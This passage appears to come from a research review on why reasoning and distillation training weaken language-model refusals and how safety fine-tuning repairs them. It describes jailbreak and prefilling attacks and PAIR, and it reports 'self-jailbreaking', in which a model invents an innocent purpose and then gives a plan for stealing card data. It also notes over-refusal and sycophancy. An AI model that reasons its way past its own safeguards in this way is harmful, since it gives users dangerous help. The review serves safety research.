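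| Safety examples added | Harm score, random | Harm score, chosen refusals | ASR, random | ASR, chosen refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 | about 58% | about 58% |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.73% | 46.94% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.39% | 20.39% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.70% | 7.79% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.12% | 6.25% |

Adding 150 selected refusals, less than 1% of the training data, halved the harm score. Careful selection helped most when the sample was small. With 500 examples, even a random sample reduced the attack success rate to under 9%. The content of the added data evidently mattered more here than who wrote it or when.

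This fits *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, which proves a limit on forgetting that depends on how much the model changes on the old task's data. Training on Alpaca alone does little to keep the model's responses to harmful requests from changing. Adding a few stored refusals puts such requests back into the training data.

As Pham and colleagues added more safety examples, the models also refused more harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). The safety gains became smaller, with little improvement between 500 and 1,000 examples.

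The main runs also appear to start from the base version of Llama 2, not the chat version. If so, the stored examples were partly teaching refusals for the first time, and the score of 2.37 does not measure erosion. The experiments also included some instruction-tuned models. For one of these, Llama 3 Instruct, increasing the number of random safety examples from 50 to 100 lowered the harm score from 1.28 to 0.83. This suggests that stored examples also help models with existing safety training, but measuring how much erosion they prevent would require the scores before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on Alpaca alone.

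## Copying another model's reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Developers often teach this to a large model by reinforcement learning and then pass it to smaller models by distillation. They collect problems with checkable answers, have the large model (the teacher) write full solutions, discard those with wrong final answers, and fine-tune the smaller model (the student) to reproduce the rest. For example, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 20,480 math problems with solutions of up to 16,384 tokens written by Qwen3-32B.

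If $z$ is the reasoning and $a$ the final answer to prompt $x$, SFT maximizes

$$\log \pi(z \mid x) + \log \pi(a \mid x, z).$$

Each example's training loss is a sum over its tokens, so if an example has 5,000 tokens of reasoning and 500 of answer, about 91% of the training signal comes from the reasoning. The student therefore mostly learns how the teacher works through a problem, and it will later write similar reasoning about any request, including a harmful one. The two SFT models that became much less safe in Cho and colleagues' comparison were trained on this kind of data.

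### Six DeepSeek models before and after distillation

The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 reasoning model into six smaller Qwen and Llama models. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, compared each with the model they took to be its starting point. They asked the models risky questions in Chinese and measured the percentage of questions that each model declined to answer (the rejection rate), answered responsibly with positive guidance (the responsibility rate), or answered harmfully (the harm rate). The table gives these percentages before and after distillation.

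| Model | Rejection rate | Responsibility rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 59.0 → 59.0 | 49.2 → 47.1 | 15.8 → 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 64.1 → 60.5 | 62.2 → 49.0 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7 → 59.4 | 44.7 → 50.8 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 63.9 → 59.4 | 63.7 → 50.5 | 0.0 → 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 63.7 → 62.9 | 63.3 → 52.7 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.5 → 55.1 | 50.3 → 53.8 | 6.9 → 3.5 |

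The rejection rate and the responsibility rate each fell in four pairs, and both fell in three. Yet harmful replies became rarer in four pairs and more common only in the two Qwen2.5 models that had given none before. Those increases are small. The percentages are consistent with a test of 463 questions, which would make 1.3% six harmful replies and 0.9% four.

With 463 questions, the standard error of a difference between two rejection rates is about 3.2 points, so even the largest drop, 4.5 points, could be due to chance. The drops of 10 to 13 points in responsibility are harder to attribute to chance. In the 32-billion-parameter model, responsibility fell by 10.6 points and rejection by only 0.9, so the model apparently still declined most of the same questions but offered less guidance. Rejection rates fell in all six pairs for questions about discrimination but rose in five for questions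 that violate social values.

These pairs may not be true before-and-after comparisons, and if they aren't, the differences between the models don't measure erosion. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026), DeepSeek built two of the students from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Zhang and colleagues used the instruction-tuned versions of both as the "before" models. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) also describes the R1-distilled series as not built on safety-trained models.

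*aiXamine* (2026) compares two kinds of distillation on the same base models. R1 distillation reduced resistance to adversarial prompts to near zero in Llama3.1-8B and lowered it sharply in Qwen2.5-14B. Iterated distillation and amplification, the method used for the Cogito models, reduced resistance moderately in Llama and improved it in Qwen. The paper attributes the drop under R1 distillation to off-policy distillation. That is possible, but the two sets of models come from different developers and differ in more than the source of their training text.

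Distilled models can also refuse too often. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), they refused 32% of harmless prompts in a test of moral judgment, compared with 0.52% for instruction-tuned models. Zhang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal.

### Self-jailbreaking

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards, often by inventing an innocent purpose for a harmful request. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that reasoning models can get past their own safeguards by inventing such a purpose themselves. One model was asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. It wrote that this is a serious crime, then that the user might be a security professional testing defenses, though the prompt didn't mention security testing, and then it provided the plan.

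On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful prompts, the attack success rate (ASR) was below 5% for the starting models and between 60% and 95% for the nine reasoning models. Self-jailbreaking appeared in 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model. The ASR includes some weak answers, because the judge scored harmfulness from 1 to 5 and any score above 1 counted as a success. A score of 2 means a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail.

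The models could still recognize harm. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, they correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in their reasoning. When Yong and Bach asked three of the models whether each prompt was safe, the models classified 95% to 99% of the prompts correctly. There was also no clear sign that the models had copied their excuses from their training data. The s1.1 models were trained on only 1,000 reasoning examples, and the researchers did not encounter common self-jailbreaking phrases such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical" in them.

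Yong and Bach looked for an internal cause in s1.1-7B's activations, the numbers the network computes at each token. They found a direction for compliance by comparing the model's activations under two instructions, to always comply and to always refuse. They found a direction for perceived harmfulness the same way, using instructions to treat every request as harmful or as harmless. Projecting activations onto a direction measures how strongly the model expresses that trait.

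Across 102 hand-checked cases, a self-jailbreaking sentence raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. The researchers had the model rewrite each of these sentences until it no longer made an excuse. The rewritten sentences hardly changed either score (−0.2 and +0.1). In another test, they artificially raised perceived harmfulness just after the excuse, and the model refused more often.

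They conclude that reasoning training makes a model more compliant, and that its excuses then make the request seem less harmful. The rewriting test supports the link between excuses and internal scores, but the reported results don't include how often a rewritten sentence led to a refusal. The compliance score was already much higher than the starting model's at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so some of the change doesn't depend on that reasoning.

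Distillation can't be the whole explanation if models trained by RL behave the same way. The nine models divide as follows.

| Reasoning training | Models |
|---|---|
| SFT | s1.1 (7B, 14B and 32B), R1-distilled Qwen 7B, R1-distilled Llama 8B |
| SFT and RL | Phi-4-mini-reasoning |
| RL, starting from an R1-distilled model | Nemotron-Research-Reasoning 1.5B |
| RL | UniReason 14B |
| Unknown | rStar-Coder 0.6B |

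Yong and Bach list Nemotron under RL alone, but they note in a footnote that its developer started from an R1-distilled Qwen model. That leaves only UniReason as evidence that self-jailbreaking can arise without reasoning copied from another model, and its history is uncertain. The paper gives UniReason's starting model only as Qwen3. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 learned to reason by distillation from a much larger model. If UniReason started from a Qwen3 chat model with similar training, it also began with copied reasoning.

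UniReason's high ASR also contrasts with the small increases Cho and colleagues found after RL with verifiable rewards. The two studies used different prompts and judges, and Cho and colleagues' largest model improved little at hard math. RL may weaken refusals mainly when it teaches a model to reason at length, but one model is not enough to establish this.

### Where the decision to refuse forms

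A chat model without reasoning has to decide whether to refuse before it writes its first word, but a reasoning model could decide at any point in its reasoning. To find out when, Yamaguchi and colleagues gave four reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. Each model wrote five separate chains of reasoning per prompt and five final answers per chain, and an evaluator scored compliance from 0 to 1.

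Suppose one chain always leads to a score of 0 and another always to 1. The standard deviation over all the answers is then 0.5, but within each chain it is zero, so the outcome depends entirely on which chain the model wrote. In all four models, fixing the chain made the outcome much more predictable. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation within a chain was 0.003.

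The researchers then chose 32 prompts per model on which the chain clearly determined the outcome. They cut each chain after its first sentence, then after its second and so on, and had the model complete it ten times from each point. The outcome was often settled after one sentence in R1-distilled Llama 8B, but was settled gradually over the whole chain in GPT-OSS-20B.

Small differences in the opening sentence of the reasoning could change whether a model complied. On a request about identity theft, the distilled Llama model's average compliance score was 0.98 when its reasoning began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" and 0.00 when it began "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". For a Qwen model distilled from the same teacher, R1, the scores were 1.00 and 0.13.

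No simple rule links an opening's wording to its score. An opening about trying to figure out how to educate someone on identity theft scored only 0.18 in the Llama model, even though it treats the request as a problem to solve rather than a request to judge.

Yamaguchi and colleagues conjecture that distillation may contribute to these early decisions, because a student imitates the form of reasoning without learning through reward what the reasoning is for. GPT-OSS-20B is also larger than the distilled Llama model, and its developer explicitly trained it to reason about written safety policies, whereas no such training is documented for the DeepSeek students. Qwen3-8B, also a distilled model, refused more readily than the DeepSeek students, so distillation doesn't always leave a model with weak refusals.

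### Three explanations for weaker refusals

A student might copy weak refusals from its teacher, but copying alone cannot explain the students' results in the Chinese test, because R1 refused more often than they did. Zhang and colleagues give averages for the six students and for all seven R1 models, which together imply that R1 had a rejection rate of about 67.6% and a harm rate of about 0.7%, compared with averages of 59.4% and 3.1% for the students. R1 would otherwise be a plausible source of weak refusals, since it gave harmful answers to all 50 prompts in a test by the security company Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania.

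*DART* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the teacher had safety mechanisms, but the student learned its reasoning ability without the constraints that keep outputs safe. The paper hypothesizes that distillation transfers explicit task knowledge but loses implicit limits on behavior. The choice of teacher can still affect the student's safety, at least when the reasoning it copies is about safety. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), different teachers produced students with different levels of safety, and larger teachers did not always produce safer students.

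Another possibility is that the student forgets its refusals, as it might after any fine-tuning. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) found support for this in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They fine-tuned a safety-trained Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on ordinary, harmless instructions. Its ASR on SORRY-Bench rose from 16.0% to 51.4% when it also learned from a larger Gemma model's token probabilities, and to 53.2% with SFT on the reference answers alone. The damage therefore didn't require a teacher, though the teacher did seem to matter for a Llama student, whose ASR on another test reached 39.8% with the teacher and 22.5% without.

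The format of the training prompts had a large effect in the same study. When Budathoki and colleagues removed the tokens that mark chat turns from the prompts, training on the teacher's outputs raised Gemma's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench by only 3.1 points. They tested every model in the chat format, so training in a different format seems to have left Gemma's chat behavior mostly unchanged.

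But a model can retain safety knowledge that it seems to have forgotten. Li and colleagues reduced harmful answers from R1-distilled models by changing only the prompt. For the Llama student, adding safe examples to the prompt lowered the share of harmful answers from 33% to 17% on one test and from 29% to 1% on another, but accuracy on grade-school math also fell, from 88% to 77%. The researchers argue that reasoning masks the model's safety mechanisms without removing them.

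They also removed connections that mattered for reasoning, which made both tested students safer, while removing 20% at random did not. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the procedure protected connections that were important on a safety dataset built from AdvBench, which was also one of the two tests. Safe examples in a prompt could also teach a student to refuse on the spot, so a recovery doesn't prove that an older mechanism was still there.

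The remaining explanation is that long reasoning gives the model more chances to produce an excuse for complying. If each sentence independently had a 1% chance of turning the model toward compliance, a chain of 100 sentences would have a 63% chance ($1-0.99^{100}$). The best evidence that reasoning matters comes from Ren and colleagues, who trained the same starting models on the same problems and final solutions, with and without the teacher's long reasoning. The ASR rose substantially with the reasoning and much less without it. Excuses appeared in 67.3% of responses after training with reasoning, 31.0% after training without it and 6.3% before training.

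The same teacher wrote the text in both versions, so training on another model's text can't by itself explain the difference. But the long version contains more of the teacher's text, so its extra harm could still come from copying the teacher's habits. The models refused some harmful requests, but they had no safety training after pretraining, so the experiment doesn't test how well a safety-trained chat model keeps its refusals.

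Greater length can't fully explain the effect either, because the distilled Llama model often settled on an outcome in its first sentence. On those prompts, the later sentences gave it few chances to change course. The evidence fits better with Ren and colleagues' suggestion that training on long solutions strengthens a general habit of searching for a way around obstacles. For a harmful request, the obstacle is the model's own refusal. A model could acquire this habit from another model's reasoning or from RL, and the habit could affect its first sentence as much as later ones.

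### An experiment to separate the explanations

A developer could train several copies of one safety-trained chat model on the same problems, keeping the copies about equally far from the original in KL divergence. Three comparisons would then help separate the explanations.

| Comparison | If refusals are copied | If refusals are forgotten | If long reasoning creates excuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with weak or strong refusals | More harm with the weak teacher | Little difference | Little difference |
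| Teacher's reasoning or the student's own, equally long | More harm with a weak teacher's | Little difference | Little difference |
| Student tested with or without reasoning | Depends on what it copied | Harm in both | Much less harm without reasoning |

Researchers have done parts of this. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes a way to weaken a teacher's refusals by varying amounts, shifting its activations along the direction associated with refusal, and to measure how much of the change reaches the student. Yong and Bach cite Jiang and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models became substantially safer when prevented from reasoning. That result favors the third explanation, though the models came from different developers and had different training.

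Chen and colleagues compared another model's answers with a model's own, but they did not publish separate safety scores. A limited search found no study that makes all three comparisons on a safety-trained model and measures its refusals before and after further training.

### What companies have published about unauthorized distillation

AI companies have made a stronger claim about distillation by competitors. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It argues that models built this way lack necessary safeguards and are unlikely to retain those of the original. Anthropic's later post, *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), repeats the concern and reports that new defenses have cut the amount of data competitors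 obtain by around 90% to 99%, but this figure doesn't measure how safe the competitors' models are.

A student model can't learn a company's account checks and external filters by imitation, because they are not part of the original model's answers. A company could measure whether the student refuses harmful requests by training an open model on its own model's outputs and giving the open model the same harmful prompts before and after training. A limited search found no such measurement from Anthropic or any other AI company.

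Tests of R1 don't fill this gap. A 2026 advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI alleges that DeepSeek used outputs from American models to train R1. If it did, R1's failure on all 50 harmful prompts shows that a partly distilled model can have weak safeguards. But there is no version of R1 trained without those outputs to compare it with.

The result also depends on the safety training that a developer adds. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, DeepSeek gave R1 a further round of RL using safety scores from a separate model, which it had trained on 106,000 prompts labeled safe or unsafe. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the six R1 students on about 50,000 safety and reasoning examples, which raised their average rejection rate from 59.4% to 66.9%. The models used to represent the students before distillation had averaged 60.7%.

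## Teaching refusals with borrowed, stored and fresh answers

Developers often repair a reasoning model's weak refusals by training it further on examples of good ones. They can borrow the examples from another model, have the model being trained write them all beforehand, or have it write new ones throughout training. Most of the models below answered many harmful requests before this training, so the experiments mainly compare how well each source of examples repairs refusals. A few models already refused fairly reliably, so their results can also show whether the training weakens refusals.

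Safety training also tends to make reasoning models worse at mathematics and code, a loss researchers call the safety tax. Much of the argument for fresh data is that it reduces this loss.

### Safe answers from another model

In 2025, Jiang and colleagues published SafeChain, a dataset of 40,000 harmful and harmless prompts with reasoning and answers by a larger model. They sampled five responses per prompt and kept the prompt only if a safety classifier accepted all five. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the larger model as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as R1 itself.

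When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned five reasoning models on SafeChain, the average share of harmful answers over three tests fell from 54.1% to 41.3%, but Qwen3-8B's share rose from 27.3% to 34.0%. Lee and colleagues also found that SafeChain made this model less safe, with its share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT rising from 4.5% to 39.0%. The model rarely gave harmful answers on that test before the training, so SafeChain eroded an existing constraint, even though its data had passed a safety check.

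Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, looked for the cause of such failures in the text of the answers. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates, collected R1's responses, and kept only those that a safety classifier accepted. They then fine-tuned four reasoning models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 of these responses and 100 answers to harmless questions. They tested the models with PAIR, an automated attack in which a language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target complies. The average attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 76% to 63%, and Qwen3-14B's fell from 92% to 90%.

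They found five risky patterns in the teacher's responses:

- The teacher never recognizes in its reasoning that the request is harmful.
- It recognizes the harm but still considers fulfilling the request ("strong vacillation").
- It rejects the harmful request but hesitates over the harmless-looking material around it, such as a character that the jailbreak asks it to play ("weak vacillation").
- It gives away harmful details while reasoning about the danger.
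- Its final answer contradicts its reasoning, for example by complying after it has decided to refuse.

The classifier removed many examples of the other patterns, but the share of responses with weak vacillation rose from 33% to 66%. To test whether this mattered, the researchers trained the R1-distilled Qwen 7B model on sets of 250 responses. Removing the other four patterns did not lower the ASR, but also removing weak vacillation lowered it from 45% to 21%.

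Filtering out every risky pattern would have left only 6.6% of the data, so the researchers instead changed the prompt for R1, the teacher, instructing it to refuse harmful requests immediately and not to consider other ways of fulfilling them. Training on the new answers lowered the four models' average ASR under PAIR from 63% to 13%. R1 wrote both sets, so the improvement came from what the answers contained. Changing the teacher had a smaller and less consistent effect. With the ordinary prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model's average ASR over three kinds of test was 38.0% with R1 as the teacher and 30.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the improved prompt, it was 6.7% with R1 and 14.7% with Gemini.

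Improving refusals had moderate side effects. On average, over-refusal rose from 2.0% in the original models to 7.5%, and the reasoning score fell from 64.8 to 62.7.

Borrowed refusals can also make chat models less safe when the models are already fairly safe. For *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 unsafe prompts in ten languages. They fine-tuned three smaller models on the responses and tested them on 3,150 other prompts, also in ten languages. All three models became less safe, even though o1-mini itself gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the test prompts.

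The researchers suspected "boundary" responses, in which o1-mini discusses a sensitive subject carefully instead of simply declining. A language model classified 33.1% of the responses as boundary responses and 57.2% as simple refusals. The table compares students trained on all the responses with students trained only on the simple refusals. GSM8K is the set of grade-school math problems, and all figures are percentages.

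| Student | ASR before | ASR, all responses | ASR, simple refusals | GSM8K before / all / simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 70.4 / 62.6 / 61.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 | 60.6 / 53.0 / 55.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 92.1 / 87.5 / 87.7 |

Llama's rise was not statistically significant, but the other two were. With simple refusals only, Llama and Qwen ended up safer than they started, while Gemma's ASR still rose, but by less than half as much. The smaller dataset may explain part of the change, since less training usually does less damage, but it can't explain why two students became safer. The loss in math was about the same with either dataset, so it seems to have a different cause from the loss in safety.

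The two studies show that the content of borrowed answers matters a great deal. Neither trained the same student models on refusals they had written themselves, so the studies don't show whether a model's own answers would do better.

### Refusals the model writes in advance

A model that complies with a harmful request may still recognize the request as harmful. Yong and Bach found this in most cases where a model's own reasoning led it to comply. Lee and colleagues' method, ThinkSafe, uses this ability to produce training data. It adds an instruction to each harmful prompt, stating that the prompt is harmful and the model should refuse. The model then writes its own reasoning and refusal. It answers harmless prompts without any added instruction. A safety classifier discards unsafe responses, and the model trains on the rest by supervised fine-tuning, with the instruction removed. All the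 responses come from the model as it was before training, so they become less like its current outputs as training proceeds.

Lee and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer a model's own refusals. They prove that, of all policies that always respond safely, the one closest to the starting model in KL divergence keeps that model's own mix of safe responses. Shenfeld and colleagues had proved the same for correct responses. ThinkSafe's instruction can change the mix of refusals as well as their number, so the proof favors ThinkSafe over a teacher only if the mix changes little enough. The proof also concerns distance from the starting model, which doesn't determine how good the refusals are.

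In tests on seven Qwen3 and R1-distilled models, ThinkSafe had the best safety results of six fine-tuning methods on all but one model. Lee and colleagues measured safety by averaging the harmful-answer rates on three tests with the over-refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. ThinkSafe lowered this combined rate from 19.6% to 4.5% for Qwen3-8B, while SafeChain raised it to 29.4%. The exception was the R1-distilled Llama 8B, where STAR-1, a borrowed set of only 1,000 examples, reached 13.6%, against 19.1% for ThinkSafe. But STAR-1 lowered that model's reasoning score from 67.7 to 64.5, while ThinkSafe left it almost unchanged at 67.6. Borrowed data did not always lower reasoning scores, as SafeChain raised Qwen3-8B's from 76.1 to 78.7.

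Having the model write its own data was not enough by itself. Lee and colleagues tried sampling without the instruction, keeping a prompt only if all five responses were safe. If the model responds safely to a prompt 90% of the time, the filter keeps the prompt with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. At 50%, the probability is about 0.03. The filter therefore mostly keeps prompts the model already answers safely. Qwen3-8B's combined rate ended at 21.3%, slightly worse than at the start.

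To test whether it matters which model writes the refusals, Lee and colleagues had two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and the R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B, produce data by the same procedure, then trained each on the other's data. The borrowed refusals worked better for the distilled model, whose combined rate fell by 14.3 points with Qwen3's data, compared with 8.0 points with its own in the main experiment. Both models' reasoning got worse, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points after training on the distilled model's data, compared with 0.5 points on its own.

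Qwen3's reasoning score fell from 64.9 to about 42, well below the 53.8 of the model that wrote the data, so copying a weaker model can't fully explain the drop. This supports the idea that training on text unlike a model's own disrupts its reasoning, but not that such text is worse for teaching refusals.

### An older model's answers with the same loss

Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared borrowed and self-written answers, using the same loss for both, in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They collected harmful requests that a model refused when they were asked plainly but answered when they were wrapped in a jailbreak. In one version, they used SFT to train the model to give the jailbreak the same refusal it had given the plain request. In the other, the previous generation of model wrote the refusals, with Gemma 2 writing for Gemma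 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers call the model's own answers fresh, but they count as stored here because the model wrote all of them before training.

The table shows the ASR on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests with jailbreaks, and the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that the model answered. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test. All figures are percentages.

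| Model | ASR before / older model's answers / own answers | Harmless requests answered, same order | MMLU, older / own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 / 3.9 / 33.7 | 98.1 / 81.9 / 92.4 | 64.3 / 65.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 / 6.1 / 11.0 | 97.1 / 69.9 / 89.4 | 81.1 / 82.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 / 11.2 / 2.9 | 98.1 / 87.5 / 73.1 | 84.9 / 85.4 |

The older model's answers gave the lower ASR for both Gemma models, and Gemini's own answers gave the lower ASR for Gemini. In every row, the data that made the model refuse more harmful requests also made it refuse more harmless ones. Neither source was clearly better at teaching the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. MMLU accuracy was always lower with the older model's answers, but by only 0.5 to 1.6 points, and the confidence intervals overlap.

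Borrowed answers did much more damage when they came from a far weaker model. Irpan and colleagues also trained models to resist sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and this time borrowed the answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gemini 2.5 Flash's MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% after training on them, but only to 89.1% after training on its own answers. With the borrowed answers, it avoided the user's wrong suggestion 81.4% of the time, down from 86.0% before training. It may not have become more sycophantic, since a model that gets many more questions wrong will more often choose the suggested answer by chance.

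### Correcting the model's fresh answers

Fu and colleagues argue that even a model's own stored refusals are an imperfect source, because the model never practices on the responses it gives during training. In their method, OPSA, the current model responds to each prompt without any instruction. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same prompt and response, but with an instruction in front. At every token, training pulls the current model's probabilities toward those of the frozen copy:

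$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=\sum_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid q)}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid c_q,q,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t})\big).$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $y$ is the fresh response, $\pi_0$ is the frozen copy and $c_q$ is the instruction. For a harmful prompt the instruction is to refuse, and for a harmless one it is to help and not refuse. The main experiments used the average of this KL divergence and its reverse.

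Suppose the current model begins its response to a harmful request with "Sure" 70% of the time and "Sorry" 30%, while the instructed copy begins with "Sure" 10% of the time and "Sorry" 90%. The divergence at this token is about 0.79. Later in the sentence, both may give the next word almost the same probability, so the divergence is near zero and the token hardly affects the update.

The method depends on an instruction that really makes the frozen copy safer. Fu and colleagues measure this with the teacher flip rate,

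$$\mathrm{TFR}(c)=\frac{\text{harmful prompts answered unsafely without } c \text{ but safely with } c}{\text{all harmful prompts}}.$$

If a model gives unsafe answers to 80 of 100 harmful prompts, and the instruction makes 60 of those answers safe, the flip rate is 60%. The researchers had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidate instructions and trained each of three models with a weak, a medium and a strong one. In every model, a higher flip rate led to fewer harmful answers after training. When trained with instructions whose flip rates were 11%, 71% and 78%, Qwen3-0.6B gave harmful answers to 73.0%, 11.4% and 5.1% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, respectively.

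Fu and colleagues report that over-refusal did not rise correspondingly, but their detailed results show a large increase on one test. Qwen3-0.6B refused 0.3% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts after training with the weak instruction and 23.5% after training with the strong one.

The main comparison uses SafeChain's prompts for all three methods. Each cell gives the harmful answer rate, over-refusal rate and average reasoning score, in percent.

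| Model | Before | SafeChain (borrowed) | ThinkSafe (stored) | OPSA (fresh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 / 1.7 / 51.7 | 46.7 / 2.5 / 39.1 | 19.0 / 14.8 / 44.3 | 15.4 / 6.4 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 / 0.2 / 71.4 | 40.5 / 1.3 / 66.3 | 13.8 / 4.6 / 67.8 | 3.9 / 11.9 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 / 0.8 / 84.0 | 34.0 / 0.8 / 84.3 | 1.1 / 8.1 / 83.3 | 1.9 / 6.2 / 86.6 |
| R1-distilled 1.5B | 73.3 / 0.7 / 61.2 | 51.1 / 2.6 / 59.8 | 42.0 / 13.9 / 57.6 | 32.3 / 6.3 / 60.9 |
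| R1-distilled 8B | 54.8 / 0.3 / 73.0 | 34.4 / 1.1 / 69.5 | 10.0 / 8.0 / 71.1 | 8.8 / 4.1 / 71.8 |

On average, ThinkSafe lowered the rate of harmful answers from 54.1% to 17.2%, and OPSA lowered it to 12.5%, so stored refusals achieved almost nine tenths of the reduction that fresh ones did. The two methods differed proportionally more in their effect on reasoning. The average reasoning score fell from 68.3 to 64.8 after ThinkSafe but only to 67.9 after OPSA, which therefore avoided most of the safety tax. Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers slightly more often after OPSA than after ThinkSafe, but it did better on reasoning and over-refusal.

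The reasoning gain is uneven too. OPSA's average lead over ThinkSafe was 8.7 points on HumanEval, a coding test, but only 0.9 points on GSM8K. HumanEval accounts for more than half of the overall gain. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

Fu and colleagues attribute OPSA's advantage to where in a response refusals form. They took 500 responses by Qwen3-0.6B to harmful prompts and compared the model's probabilities with those of the instructed copy, token by token. The KL divergence between the two peaked within the first 10 tokens and declined after about the 30th. It was especially large at words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure," "Here" and "Certainly," and at formatting marks.

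In a refusal of 500 tokens, the first 10 supply only 2% of the terms in the SFT loss. The researchers argue that SFT therefore dilutes the most important correction and disturbs the rest of the response. But although the loss weights all tokens equally, SFT changes the model most where the target token was unlikely, which will often include the refusal's opening word.

After training, the OPSA model matched the instructed copy more closely in the early tokens than the ThinkSafe model did. This is weak evidence for fresh data, because OPSA directly trains the model to minimize this difference and ThinkSafe does not.

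Prefilling attacks are a more independent test. The attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer, and the model has to continue from there. OPSA did better than ThinkSafe on all five models. The attack success rate for the R1-distilled 1.5B model was 3.6% with OPSA and 14.3% with ThinkSafe, and for Qwen3-1.7B it was 0% and 3.8%. These results are consistent with OPSA strengthening refusal early in the response, including after a compliant opening.

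OPSA's advantage was smaller or absent against other attacks. PAIR attacks succeeded more often after OPSA than after ThinkSafe on three of the five models. Jailbreaks written by people succeeded against the R1-distilled 8B model 20.9% of the time after OPSA and 10.8% after ThinkSafe.

### Freshness or the loss function

OPSA and ThinkSafe differ in more than the age of the responses. ThinkSafe's loss uses one stored token at each position, while OPSA's uses the frozen copy's probabilities for every possible next token. Unlike ThinkSafe, OPSA also instructs the copy to help with harmless prompts, which could explain some of the reduction in over-refusal. A direct test of whether age matters would keep OPSA's loss and instructions but replace the fresh responses $y$ with stored ones. A limited search found no such experiment.

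Lee and colleagues came close in a version of ThinkSafe for Qwen3-0.6B. They kept the stored responses but replaced the loss on harmless prompts with the KL divergence from the original model at each token. They compared this version with on-policy self-distillation, which resembles OPSA, and with GRPO. In the table, the combined rate is again the average of three harmful-answer rates and over-refusal. The hours include the time taken to generate ThinkSafe's data.

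| Training | Responses | Combined rate | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 48.2% | 45.0% | None |
| ThinkSafe | Stored | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with per-token KL | Stored | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.45 |
| On-policy self-distillation | Fresh | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |
| GRPO | Fresh | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |

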